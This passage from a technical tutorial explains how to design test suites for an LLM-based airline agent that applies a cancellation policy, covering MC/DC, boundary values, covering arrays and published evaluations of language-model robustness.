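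Of the 80 relevant tests that people had missed, 67 were negative. The designers said they often write tests from past experience instead of working through the combinations, and the study found that they tend to favor positive cases over negative ones. For an airline, the neglected tests would be those in which the agent should refuse a request.

CiRA did not reproduce 163 of the manual tests. For 85 of them, the requirement left out information that the testers knew from experience. Another 50 came from sentences that the classifier hadn't recognised as conditionals, and 14 were missing because of errors in extracting the logic. The last 14 were superfluous, so CiRA was right to omit them. Of the 56 additional tests that the designers rejected, 36 described combinations that can't occur in practice and 20 came from extraction errors.

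A better language model would probably fix most of the extraction errors, since CiRA relies on models from 2019 or earlier. But it wouldn't supply the missing information, which accounts for more than half of the failures. It might guess at that information, in which case the suite would include tests based on the guess. The 71.8% also covers only requirements with a conditional, which were 55% of the total.

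In a later test on the German Corona-Warn-App, Frattini and colleagues found that CiRA identified the correct variables in 84.5% of cases and the correct combinations of values in 92.3%. The test was small, since only 26 of the 72 sentences contained a conditional.

For policies, CiRA's most serious limit is that it reads one sentence at a time, so its graph leaves out an exception that comes two sentences after the rule. The tool also can't connect rules when the effect of one is a condition of another, and it has labels for at most three causes, so even the single sentence of the cancellation policy is too complex for it. Systems that use a large language model for extraction can read more at once. Policy-to-Tests, for example, worked best on whole paragraphs, though its low scores for conditions suggest that longer passages alone don't solve the problem.

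### MC/DC

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests that show each condition can change the outcome on its own. In its strict form, every condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and have opposite expected results. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, explain that the criterion was developed to test complex logic in safety-critical software. The aviation standard DO-178B requires it for the most critical class of aircraft software.

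For the cancellation policy, it is easiest to start with the conditions that leave the least choice:

- Insurance matters only if the traveller hasn't flown, the booking is neither recent nor in business class, and the reason is covered. The pair for I must therefore be 00011 and 00001.
- By the same argument, the pair for R must be 00011 and 00010.
- H matters only if no other ground applies. The tester can take 00001, which is already in the suite, and make the booking recent, which gives 01001.
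- For B, she can take 00001 again and change the ticket to business class, which gives 00101.
- F matters only if some ground applies. She can take 00011 and let the traveller fly the first leg, which gives 10011.

The result is a suite of six tests:

| Test | The traveller | Expected result | Conditions it helps isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00011 | is insured and ill | cancel | F, I, R |
| 00001 | is ill but uninsured | refuse | H, B, I |
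| 00010 | is insured but has changed her mind | refuse | R |
| 01001 | is ill and uninsured, but booked this morning | cancel | H |
| 00101 | is ill and uninsured, but has a business-class ticket | cancel | B |
| 10011 | is insured and ill, but has flown the first leg | refuse | F |

These tests also cover the decision table, with exactly one per row. There are no more of them than in the weak suite that filled every dash with "no", but unlike that suite, they are guaranteed to catch any agent that ignores a condition. Such an agent gives the same answer to both tests in that condition's pair. The right answers differ, so the agent must fail one of them. This assumes that the agent answers consistently and that the two requests differ in nothing else that could affect its answer.

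Choosing the tests at random would work far worse. If five faulty agents each ignore a different condition but apply the rest of the policy correctly, the six tests catch all five. Only about one in 400 random sets of six different situations from the 32 would catch them all, mainly because the agents that ignore insurance or the reason are each wrong in just one situation.

The six tests still miss some faults, such as applying "unless" only to the insurance ground, so passing them doesn't prove that the agent follows the policy.

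#### Why six tests are the minimum

Five conditions need at least six tests. If each test is a dot and a line joins the two tests in each pair, there are five lines, one per condition. The lines can't form a loop, because each line changes a different condition, and returning to the starting test would require changing every condition back. Five lines without a loop connect at least six dots. In general, *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests.

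This applies to the strict form of MC/DC. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (Chilenski, 2001) also studies a looser form called masking MC/DC, in which other conditions may change between the two tests as long as only the condition of interest can influence the outcome. One test can then be part of more pairs, so the theoretical minimum falls to 2√*n* tests, rounded up. For the largest expression in Chilenski's sample, which has 76 conditions, the minimum would be 18 tests instead of 77.

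The looser form needs six tests for the cancellation policy, the same number as the strict form. Three must show the agent cancelling, each on a different one of the three grounds alone. Two must show it refusing, one when the traveller lacks only insurance and one when the traveller lacks only a covered reason. The sixth must show it refusing because the traveller has flown. No single test can meet two of these requirements. The looser form does allow more choice, since 117 six-test suites satisfy it, compared with 12 for the strict form.

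Chilenski recommends masking MC/DC for aircraft software because more suites satisfy it and it detects errors almost as well as the strict form. That makes sense when engineers check whether their existing tests cover a program. A tester who designs a policy suite from scratch can usually choose the strict form, which makes failures easier to interpret. If the agent passes test 00011 and fails test 00010, the two tests differ only in the reason for cancelling.

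The strict form needs conditions that can vary separately. Suppose an airline gives a full refund within 24 hours and a partial refund within seven days. Any booking within the 24-hour limit is also within the seven-day limit, so some pairs may be impossible and the tester may have to use the looser form. These impossible cases are like CiRA's infeasible tests, and someone who knows the airline's bookings has to find them.

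#### The tests that depend on "only if"

The expected results of 00001 and 00010, in which the traveller has no ground for cancelling, depend on reading "if" as "only if".

These two tests appear in the pairs for H, B, I and R, so if the owner hasn't confirmed that reading, the suite isolates only one of the five conditions, the exception for flown trips. Choosing different tests wouldn't help, because without a default the policy contains no rule that a missing ground changes the outcome. Negative tests were also the kind that people at CiRA's three companies most often left out, so a suite written from experience could easily lack both of these tests.

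### How many faults the criteria catch

The best evidence of how these criteria perform on real specifications comes from aircraft software. Such evidence matters because a hand-picked example can make any criterion look good.

Whalen and colleagues rewrote each of 293 requirements for a flight guidance system as a logical formula, then generated three test suites. The first had a test for each requirement, the second satisfied antecedent coverage, and the third applied an adapted form of MC/DC to the requirements. They ran all three on a detailed model of the system and measured MC/DC coverage of the model to see how much of the system's logic each suite exercised.

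| Criterion applied to the requirements | Tests | MC/DC coverage of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One test per requirement | 293 | 0.32% |
| Antecedent coverage | 293 | 23.87% |
| Adapted MC/DC | 715 | 53.53% |

These figures measure coverage, not faults found. The first suite did so badly because the automatic generator accepted any test that met the requirement, often one in which nothing happened.

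Even the strictest suite covered only about half of the model's logic, partly because many requirements used named terms, such as "independent mode", whose definitions contained further conditions. Writing out the definition of "independent mode" produced 13 more tests. A policy has the same problem if it lets "eligible travellers" cancel and defines eligibility on another page. The tester should replace such terms with their definitions before deriving the tests, because MC/DC otherwise treats the whole definition as a single condition.

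The generator also found no test for 172 of the 887 demonstrations that the adapted criterion required. In each case, the condition could not affect whether the requirement held in the model. Whalen and colleagues called the number "startling" and found several previously unknown weaknesses in their requirements by examining these cases. A tester who can't find a pair for a condition in a policy should ask the policy's owner why the condition is there.

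In a follow-up with the same main title, Staats, Whalen and colleagues measured fault detection directly. They used four avionics systems and made 600 mutants of each. For every suite that satisfied a criterion, they built a random suite of about the same size. The table gives the average share of mutants that each kind of suite caught, with the matching random suites in brackets:

| Criterion | DWM 1 | DWM 2 | Latctl | Vertmax |
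|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per requirement | 77.8% (78.7%) | 0.0% (1.6%) | 17.1% (49.8%) | 22.4% (26.6%) |
| Antecedent coverage | 78.6% (78.7%) | 0.0% (1.3%) | 59.0% (62.1%) | 46.9% (42.5%) |
| Adapted MC/DC | 88.0% (81.6%) | 5.4% (9.4%) | 85.2% (82.7%) | 81.5% (72.2%) |

One test per requirement did worse than random testing on all four systems. Antecedent coverage beat random testing on only one system, and the adapted MC/DC beat it on three. The generated tests were close to a worst case, because the tool chose the simplest test that met each criterion, and an expert would probably write better ones. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a report whose only claim is that a suite covers every clause.

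The requirements for DWM 2 split complex logic into several simple expressions, so the adapted MC/DC required few combinations, which helps explain its poor result there. Staats and colleagues show that rewriting a requirement as a single expression with the same meaning leads to more demanding tests. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2014) examines the same issue for programs and models.

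This matters for the rule model in the previous section, which lists the three grounds and the exception as separate items. If the tester applies MC/DC to each item alone, she might test the exception with a traveller who has already flown but also has no ground for cancelling. An agent that ignores the exception would still refuse the request, and so pass the test. She should first combine the items into a single formula, "not F, and (H or B or (I and R))", and derive the tests from it.

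Some types of faults are also harder to catch than others. Weyuker, Goradia and Singh studied several strategies for deriving tests from logical formulas in *Automatically generating test data from a Boolean specification* (1994). According to Kuhn's *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing* (1998), their tests caught every fault that reversed a whole expression, slightly fewer of those that reversed a single condition, and fewer still of those that replaced one condition with another. Faults in how the conditions were grouped were the hardest to catch.

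Kuhn explains part of this order by working out where each fault changes the outcome. The insurance ground shows the idea:

| Fault in "insured and covered reason" | Situations with a wrong outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent reverses the whole ground | 00000, 00001, 00010, 00011 |
| The agent reverses only the insurance condition | 00001, 00011 |
| The agent checks the reason twice and never the insurance | 00001 |

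Any test that catches the last fault also catches the other two, but the reverse isn't true, so a tester should aim at the faults that are hardest to detect. The last fault amounts to a missing condition. Kuhn cites a study of bug reports on Usenet, an early internet forum, in which about half of the faults were omissions. Those were bugs in ordinary programs, so the share may be quite different for language models. Still, an agent overlooking one condition in a long policy is an obvious concern, and MC/DC is well suited to finding that fault.

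### All situations

The strictest criterion is to test every combination of conditions. The cancellation policy has five conditions, so this takes 32 tests. If the agent answers consistently and its decision depends only on those five conditions, passing all 32 proves that its logic is right.

No smaller suite can give this guarantee for every possible fault. Each of the 32 situations has two possible outcomes, so there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) ways to assign outcomes to them. A suite of six tests checks only six outcomes, so 2²⁶ (about 67 million) assignments would pass it, and only one of them is correct.

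Chilenski uses this kind of count to estimate how well MC/DC detects errors. Six tests rule out about 98.4% of the wrong assignments. The calculation treats every wrong assignment as equally likely and, as Chilenski acknowledges, depends only on the number of tests. Six tests in which every traveller has flown would get the same 98.4%, even though an agent that refuses everyone would pass them. Chilenski leaves open whether MC/DC does better than the same number of random tests on real errors. *Comments on the probability model for the modified condition/decision coverage method* re-examines the claims based on this model and proposes experiments to estimate its parameters.

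Kandl and Chandrashekar object to MC/DC because it detects fewer errors than testing all combinations of conditions. They strongly recommend testing all combinations in safety-relevant software when the number of conditions is limited and the programming language uses short-circuit evaluation, in which a program stops checking conditions once the result is determined. If a program checks F, H, B, I and R in that order, it can take only six paths, one for each row of the decision table, so testing all combinations of the conditions it actually checks would take six tests.

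The tester can't reduce the number of tests this way when the agent is based on a language model. The model processes the whole request, so a business-class ticket might change its decision even when the traveller has already flown. To rule this out, the tester has to test all 32 situations.

That is often practical for a single rule. Chilenski collected 20,256 logical expressions from five airborne systems, and 98.5% of them had five conditions or fewer. Policies may well be more complicated, and an overriding rule elsewhere adds its own conditions. If the airline also bans cancellations for group bookings, the number of situations doubles to 64, while the minimum for MC/DC rises from six tests to seven.

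A reasonable compromise is to run every situation once when a rule has up to about five conditions, and to use MC/DC for larger rules. With five conditions, the six MC/DC tests remain useful even when the tester can run all 32 situations, because she may want to repeat them in several wordings or languages. Repeating six tests in ten versions takes 60 requests instead of 320.

### Boundary values

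Testing all 32 situations can still miss a wrong time limit. Whether condition H is true depends on how the age of the booking compares with 24 hours. A tester who needs one recent booking and one older one will naturally choose one from this morning and one from last month. Those tests would pass with any limit between the two ages.

About 32% of the conditions in Chilenski's sample of airborne software compared values instead of reading a true-or-false value. Chilenski suggests extending MC/DC by testing each comparison with the value at the limit, just below it and just above it. All three tests are needed to tell the six possible comparisons apart ("less than", "at most", "equal to" and so on).

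For the cancellation policy, the tests should use a traveller for whom the age of the booking decides the outcome, such as the uninsured traveller with the flu. If she had a business-class ticket, the agent should cancel whatever the age, and the test would say nothing about the limit. Suppose the airline has decided that a booking exactly 24 hours old still qualifies:

| Age of booking | Right outcome | Agent with a 48-hour limit | Agent with a 12-hour limit | Agent that requires less than 24 hours |
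|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | cancel | cancel | cancel | cancel |
| 23 hours 59 minutes | cancel | cancel | **refuse** | cancel |
| 24 hours | cancel | cancel | **refuse** | **refuse** |
| 24 hours 1 minute | refuse | **cancel** | refuse | refuse |
| 3 days | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The bold entries are wrong. A three-day-old booking can't reveal the 48-hour limit, because the agent should refuse it under either limit. The hour-old booking reveals none of the three faults. Each of the tests at the three ages around the limit catches at least one fault, and only the test at exactly 24 hours catches the agent that requires bookings to be less than 24 hours old.

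Checking these values adds only one test to the suite. The tester can set the booking in 01001 to 23 hours and 59 minutes and the one in 00001 to 24 hours and one minute. The new test, at exactly 24 hours, brings the suite to seven. Chilenski didn't study whether the extra tests are worth the effort in aircraft software, but sending one more request to an airline agent takes little effort.

The test at exactly 24 hours needs a fixed clock. Otherwise a booking that is 24 hours old when the conversation starts will be older by the time the agent looks it up, and the agent will be right to refuse.

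## Combining rule conditions with the circumstances of a request

The rule tests specify the facts about the traveller and her booking, but not how she asks. An agent that refuses a polite traveller with no grounds for cancelling might give in if she is angry. It might also overlook a request to cancel that arrives with two others. The policy doesn't mention tone or the number of requests, so neither should change the outcome. The tester has to check that they don't, and the number of combinations of rule conditions and circumstances grows quickly.

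### Nine tests for 81 combinations

Suppose the tester chooses four circumstances with three values each:

| Circumstance | Values |
|---|---|
| The traveller's manner | polite, neutral, angry |
| Wording | plain, rambling, slang |
| Deciding fact | stated, left in the records, misstated |
| Requests at once | one, two, three |

The deciding fact is a detail in the booking record that affects the outcome, such as whether a traveller with the flu has insurance. The traveller can state it correctly, leave the agent to look it up, or get it wrong.

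These values give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. But many faults may need only one or two particular circumstances. For example, an agent might believe a false claim only when the traveller is angry. To catch every fault of this kind, each pair of values has to appear in at least one test. There are six ways to choose two of the four circumstances, and each choice has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs. A single test contains six pairs, so the tester needs at least nine tests. Nine are also enough:

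| Test | Manner | Wording | Deciding fact | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polite | plain | stated | one |
| 2 | polite | rambling | in the records | three |
| 3 | polite | slang | misstated | two |
| 4 | neutral | plain | in the records | two |
| 5 | neutral | rambling | misstated | one |
| 6 | neutral | slang | stated | three |
| 7 | angry | plain | misstated | three |
| 8 | angry | rambling | stated | two |
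| 9 | angry | slang | in the records | one |

The angry traveller who misstates the deciding fact is in test 7.

This table is a covering array of strength 2, because it includes every combination of values for any two factors. An array of strength *t* includes every combination of values for any *t* factors. *k* factors with *v* values each have C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ such combinations, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *k* factors.

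For strength 3, the four circumstances have 4 × 27 = 108 triples of values. The nine tests cover 36 of them, so they would miss two thirds of the faults that appear only with a particular triple. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests.

The guarantee applies only to the listed circumstances, which a language model can help identify. *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models*, a paper from IBM, reports that models easily supply the factors and values for common testing scenarios. The tester still has to check whether any suggested factor changes the right outcome, because factors that change it belong in the rule model.

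### Crossing the circumstances with the rule tests

The rule suite has seven tests, six for MC/DC and one for a booking that is exactly 24 hours old. Running each test in the nine sets of circumstances gives 63 cases, compared with 567 for all 81 combinations of circumstances.

For example, rule test 00001, in which the traveller is ill but uninsured, can be combined with the circumstances of test 7. An angry traveller writes in plain words that she has the flu, is insured and wants to cancel. She also asks for a vegetarian meal on another trip and for her air miles balance. The booking record shows no insurance. The agent should refuse to cancel, because the policy depends on whether she is insured, not on whether she says she is.

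If the agent answers consistently, the 63 cases expose every fault that depends on one of the seven rule situations and at most two circumstances. They also include each MC/DC pair nine times. If the agent passes 00011 and fails 00010 when both travellers are angry and write in slang, neither tone nor wording can explain the difference.

The tester could instead give each rule test its own nine rows. The 81 combinations divide into nine non-overlapping arrays of nine rows, and any seven of these arrays together contain all 108 triples. The suite would therefore cover every triple with at least one rule test and still have 63 cases. However, the two tests in an MC/DC pair would then also differ in their circumstances, which makes a failure harder to explain. Using the same nine rows throughout is probably better for a first suite.

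Another shortcut is to put the five rule conditions and the four circumstances into one pairwise array. Eighteen tests are enough, because the tester can use the nine rows twice and reverse all five conditions the second time. However, this array doesn't guarantee that any traveller depends on the insurance ground, and if one does, she may appear in only one set of circumstances.

The guarantee that pairwise coverage gives therefore depends on how the factors are defined. Wan and Wang (2026) make this point in *M3-Test*, which tests models that answer questions about images. They used 20 ways to degrade the image and 20 ways to garble the question. If the image change and the question change are the only two factors, pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations. If the type and strength of each change are separate factors, 25 tests are enough, but the guarantee is much weaker. Crossing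 the rule tests with the circumstances treats each rule situation as a single value, which keeps its five conditions together.

### How a tool builds a covering array

Mathematicians have formulas for some arrays, including the one with nine rows, but the formulas often require every factor to have the same number of values. Tools usually build the array step by step instead. *In-Parameter-Order* (Lei, 2005) describes a method that adds one factor at a time. Its example has two factors with two values each and one with three. These could be the factors in a smaller version of the airline problem: manner (polite or angry), wording (plain or slang) and the deciding fact (stated, in the records or misstated).

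1. The tool writes out all combinations of the first two factors, which gives four rows.
2. It adds a value of the third factor to each row, a step called horizontal growth. A later version of the method picks the value that covers the most new pairs each time. The first three rows get "stated", "in the records" and "misstated". For the angry traveller who writes in slang, "stated" adds two new pairs and each of the other values adds only one, so the tool picks "stated".
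3. It adds rows for any pairs that are still missing, which is called vertical growth. Four are missing here: angry with "in the records", plain with "in the records", polite with "misstated", and slang with "misstated". Two new rows cover them.

| Row | Manner | Wording | Deciding fact | Added in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polite | plain | stated | steps 1 and 2 |
| 2 | polite | slang | in the records | steps 1 and 2 |
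| 3 | angry | plain | misstated | steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | angry | slang | stated | steps 1 and 2 |
| 5 | angry | plain | in the records | step 3 |
| 6 | polite | slang | misstated | step 3 |

Six tests replace the 12 that would cover every combination. No smaller suite would work, because manner and the deciding fact alone have six pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them. To add a fourth factor, the tool would repeat steps 2 and 3.

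*IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues) extends the method to any strength *t* by starting with all combinations of values for the first *t* factors. In its strength-3 example, with three yes/no factors and one three-value factor, the tool starts with eight tests and ends with 14. Twelve would be enough, so the method doesn't always find the smallest suite. Finding the smallest suite is computationally hard, and running two extra tests usually takes less work than searching for it.

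The number of tests grows much faster with the number of values per factor than with the number of factors. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ × log *n* for *n* factors with *v* values each, when the suite covers every combination of values for any *t* factors. Twenty factors with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but Lei and colleagues cite a pairwise suite with only 180 tests. A tester who wants more varied requests should therefore add another circumstance before splitting "angry" into five degrees of anger.

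### Impossible combinations

Some combinations can't occur, and the tester has to enter them in the tool as constraints. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One constraint rules out a local network when Linux runs with Internet Explorer. This leaves 34 of the 36 combinations, and nine tests cover every pair that is still possible.

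The tool has to know about the constraints while it builds the array, because deleting impossible rows afterward can also remove the only row that covers some possible pair. Suppose the airline's web form has a menu of reasons and no text box, so a traveller who uses it can't write in slang. If the tester deletes a row that combines the form with slang, she may also lose the only test in which someone uses the form and misstates a fact. Constraints also make the smallest suite harder to find. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, note that the pairwise problem for yes/no factors is easy without forbidden pairs but NP-hard with them, so no known method solves every case quickly.

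Requests in ordinary language also need constraints on their content. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that help drivers find places. It removed the type of food and the price range from requests for a hospital, because a language model would have written nonsensical requests if it had to include both.

The airline example has a similar problem. The reason for cancelling usually appears only in the traveller's message, not in the records. For rule test 00010, in which an insured traveller has changed her mind, the tester can use the ticket class as the deciding fact instead. The traveller might wrongly describe her economy ticket as business class.

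The tester should forbid only impossible combinations and allow odd ones. For example, a traveller could have booked in the last 24 hours and already flown, if they bought the ticket this morning and flew the first leg by lunchtime.

### How many factors real failures need

Pairwise coverage is enough only if failures depend on at most two factors. The NIST study *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines whether this is true of ordinary software by counting how many conditions must coincide to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two.

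Researchers found that failures in several kinds of software needed only a few conditions to trigger them. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the failures in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. (Another 233 recalls didn't include enough detail to tell.) In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The researchers also analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that a single value triggered 67% of that system's failures, at most two values triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%.

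NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, because testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs.

The data probably understate how many conditions failures depend on. A failure that needs eight particular values rarely happens, so people rarely report it. Reports may also leave out conditions that seem normal. A complaint about the agent that never checks the reason for an insured cancellation would probably mention only the insurance and the missing reason, although the failure depends on all five conditions. An early NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

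There are further reasons to doubt that the rule applies to language models. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their claim to software whose variables have few possible values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A conversation with an airline agent can have any wording, and the order of the messages may matter.

The likely cause of the pattern is also missing from language models. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) compares the failures with 7,685 expressions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software, and finds that the number of factors in a failure is distributed much like the number of conditions in a statement. If failures rarely involve seven factors because programmers rarely write statements with seven conditions, the rule gives no reason to expect the same of a language model, which doesn't reach its answer through such statements. Many features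 of a request could each shift the model's answer slightly, and a failure might occur only when most of them are present.

The interaction rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for the circumstances, but six isn't a safe upper limit on the number of interacting factors. The tester can get some evidence from the agent by running a strength-3 array once to see whether it reveals failures that the pairwise array missed.

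### A pairwise suite for the five conditions

Covering arrays also work on the rule conditions themselves. Five yes/no conditions have 40 pairs of values, and these six tests cover them all:

| Test (F, H, B, I, R) | The traveller | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 00000 | has no ground for cancelling | refuse |
| 11001 | has flown, booked recently and is ill | refuse |
| 10101 | has flown, has a business-class ticket and is ill | refuse |
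| 10010 | has flown and is insured, but has no covered reason | refuse |
| 01111 | hasn't flown and has every ground | cancel |
| 01110 | hasn't flown, booked recently and has an insured business-class ticket, but no covered reason | cancel |

Serra and colleagues prove a rule that makes this easy to check. Any two columns contain every pair of values if each column has three zeros and three ones, no two columns are the same, and no column is another with its zeros and ones swapped. The columns here are 011100 for F, 010011 for H, 001011 for B, 000111 for I and 011010 for R, and they meet all three conditions. Suppose F and H never had the values 0 and 1 together. Then H would be 0 in all three rows where F is 0, and since H has only three zeros, the two columns would be identical. The same reasoning works for the other pairs of values.

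Six tests is also the minimum. By a formula that Serra and colleagues give, *N* tests can cover at most C(*N* − 1, *N*/2) yes/no factors in pairs, with *N*/2 rounded up. Five tests can therefore cover only four factors, while six can cover up to ten.

This suite is as small as the MC/DC suite, but none of its six tests makes the insurance ground decide the outcome. That happens only in situation 00011, which requires a specific value for each of the five conditions. The only test with both insurance and a covered reason is 01111, and that traveller could cancel anyway because she booked recently and has a business-class ticket. An agent that ignores the insurance ground could therefore pass all six tests.

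Swapping true and false in any column gives another valid array, so the tester could pick one that includes 00011. If she chooses the columns to swap at random, the chance that 00011 is among the six tests is 6 in 32, or about 19%.

Raising the strength to 4 doesn't solve the problem either. Exactly two suites of sixteen tests cover every combination of any four conditions. One contains all situations with an even number of true conditions, and the other contains all those with an odd number. The odd suite leaves out 00011, so an agent without the insurance ground passes it. The even suite includes 00011 but leaves out 00010 and 00001, so an agent that never checks the reason passes it, and so does one that never checks for insurance. Only strength 5, which requires all 32 situations, guarantees that the suite includes all three. The six MC/DC tests include them because the tester derived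 those tests from the formula.

The problem grows as policies get longer and have more exceptions. Each condition is true in about half the rows of a small pairwise array, so the traveller has flown in three of the six tests here, and nothing else affects the outcome of those three. With three separate exceptions, only about one row in eight would have none of them, and the agent could pass nearly all the others by refusing.

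Pairwise coverage suits the circumstances of a request because they do not change the right outcome, so no combination hides another, and because nobody knows in advance which combination will confuse the agent. For rule conditions, pairwise coverage is useful as the main method only when a policy consists of many short rules that hardly affect each other. Nine tests cover every pair among 40 conditions, while strict MC/DC would need at least 41 if all 40 belonged to one rule.

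For a rule like the cancellation policy, pairwise coverage works better as a supplement to MC/DC. The six MC/DC tests cover 30 of the 40 pairs and miss the other ten because they change so few conditions at a time. Adding 11100 and 01111 covers those ten. The first is a flown business-class booking from the last 24 hours, so it also catches an agent that applies "unless" only to the insurance ground. Lei's program can extend an existing set of tests, so this step can be automated.

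### Evidence from language models

The studies of language models disagree about how well covering arrays work, partly because they measure different things.

The most favourable result comes from Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. They reordered the four answers in multiple-choice questions and checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo still chose the same answer. They used six of the 24 possible orders, chosen so that any three answers appear in every possible order. Such a set is called a sequence covering array, and a tester could also use one to vary the order in which a traveller gives her facts.

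Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the six orders with all 23 alternatives to the original in four subjects with 100 questions each. The six found between 78% and 100% of the questions on which the model changed its answer at least once. That is a good result for about a quarter of the tests, but the researchers didn't compare their array with six random orders, which might have done nearly as well. The model also sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same question, so chance explains some of the changes. They conclude that a test suite for language models may need to include each combination more than once.

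Wan and Wang did make the comparison with random tests. They combined five ways of degrading an image with five ways of garbling the question, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions and four models. Because they had recorded every result, they could check what any smaller suite would have missed.

They started with questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and after each of the 40 single changes. For the two Qwen models in the study, between 26% and 29% of these questions still failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. An average over all tests would have hidden the problem. The researchers then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations:

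| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise arrays beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 did worse than trying the strongest changes first. Wan and Wang explain that the failures needed particular values of all four factors, which is more than a pairwise array covers. Testing only the strongest changes would still miss some failures, because 11% to 14% of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed on another combination. The airline agent may therefore handle a furious traveller writing in heavy slang and still fail with a milder one.

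These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may fail less often. The failures look real, though. When the researchers repeated the tests on the Qwen models, about 90% of those that had failed did so again, while less than 1% of similar tests that had passed then failed.

Sorokin and colleagues compared covering arrays with a search that uses earlier results to choose new tests. Their method describes each request by its style, its content and any errors in it, such as missing words, and a language model turns the description into a message. The search starts with 20 random combinations. It keeps those that come closest to making the system under test fail, swaps values between them, changes a few values at random and tries again. They compared this search with a suite based on 4-way combinations, random search and, for safety, an existing tool called ASTRAL that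 also aims for coverage.

In two hours of safety tests on each of six models, tests from the evolutionary search exposed failures 2.2 times as often, on average, as tests from the best alternative. For two navigation assistants, one of them from BMW, the ratio was 2.5 after three hours. Even GPT-5-Chat, the model that failed least, failed 27% of the safety tests and 24% of the navigation tests that the search produced. In the safety tests, the 4-way suite did about as well as random search, so covering more combinations gave little advantage.

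A high failure count can come from finding the same weakness many times. Sorokin and colleagues therefore grouped similar failures into clusters and measured how many of the clusters each method reached:

| System | Evolutionary search | 4-way combinations | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| Safety, Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Safety, GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% |
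| Navigation with public data, GPT-5-Chat | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| BMW navigation, GPT-5-Chat | 99% | 95% | 96% |

On the weaker models, the search found more failures but fewer kinds of failure. On GPT-5-Chat, it found more of both. The GPT-5-Chat result is more relevant to current agents, which are even stronger.

The failure counts also depend on the judge model. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a judge that misses no failures and raises no false alarms, was 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. A search for low scores will tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as the system's, so its real advantage may be smaller. This is less of a problem for an airline suite when a program can check the booking database.

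A search shows where the agent fails, but the failure rate in a search doesn't indicate how often real travellers would meet a failure. If the search finds no failures, the tester can't easily say what she has ruled out. After running the 63 cases chosen for coverage, by contrast, she can list exactly which pairs of circumstances the agent handled in each rule situation.

A tester can divide a fixed number of tests between the two methods, first running the 63 cases and then searching around the failures by changing one circumstance at a time. She should also keep the results, since they may show which changes to try first on the next version of the agent. With only ten tests per question, Wan and Wang found about 70% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models when they used an order learned from other models, compared with about 30% when they started with the strongest changes.

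## Writing the requests and fixing the expected results

An airline agent can't respond to a row of digits, so the tester has to turn each row into a test case with database records, a traveller's message, and an expected result. This work is mostly clerical, but many published benchmarks contain mistakes made at this step.

### From a row to a test case

In row 10011, an insured traveller is ill but has already flown the first leg. A full test case might look like this:

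| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Clock | Tuesday 12 May 2026, 10:00 |
| Booking | K7QX2M, one passenger (Marta Ruiz), economy, booked on 21 April 2026, insured, active |
| Flights | 9 May, Madrid to Oslo: flown. 16 May, Oslo to Madrid: open |
| Message | "This is Marta Ruiz, booking K7QX2M. I've got the flu and can't travel on Saturday. Please cancel my booking." |
| Expected database | The booking is still active, and there is no refund |
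| Expected reply | The agent declines to cancel |

The test case sets every condition. The flight list makes F true, and the booking date and the clock together make H false. The record shows an economy ticket with insurance, and the message gives the covered reason.

The message doesn't mention the outbound flight, so the agent has to find it in the record. In a second version, Marta could state the deciding fact by adding that she flew out on Saturday, and in a third she could misstate it by claiming that she never took the outbound flight. The expected result is the same in all three versions, as long as the airline goes by its own records.

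A language model can write the message, but the expected result should come from the rule model, which a short program can apply to the five values. If the language model also chooses the expected result, one misreading of the policy can affect both. For example, if it applies "unless" only to the insurance ground, it might write a natural message from a business-class traveller who has flown out and set cancellation as the expected result. The case would look normal but fail every agent that follows the policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* proposes using separate models for the policy code and its tests to reduce the risk of such correlated errors.

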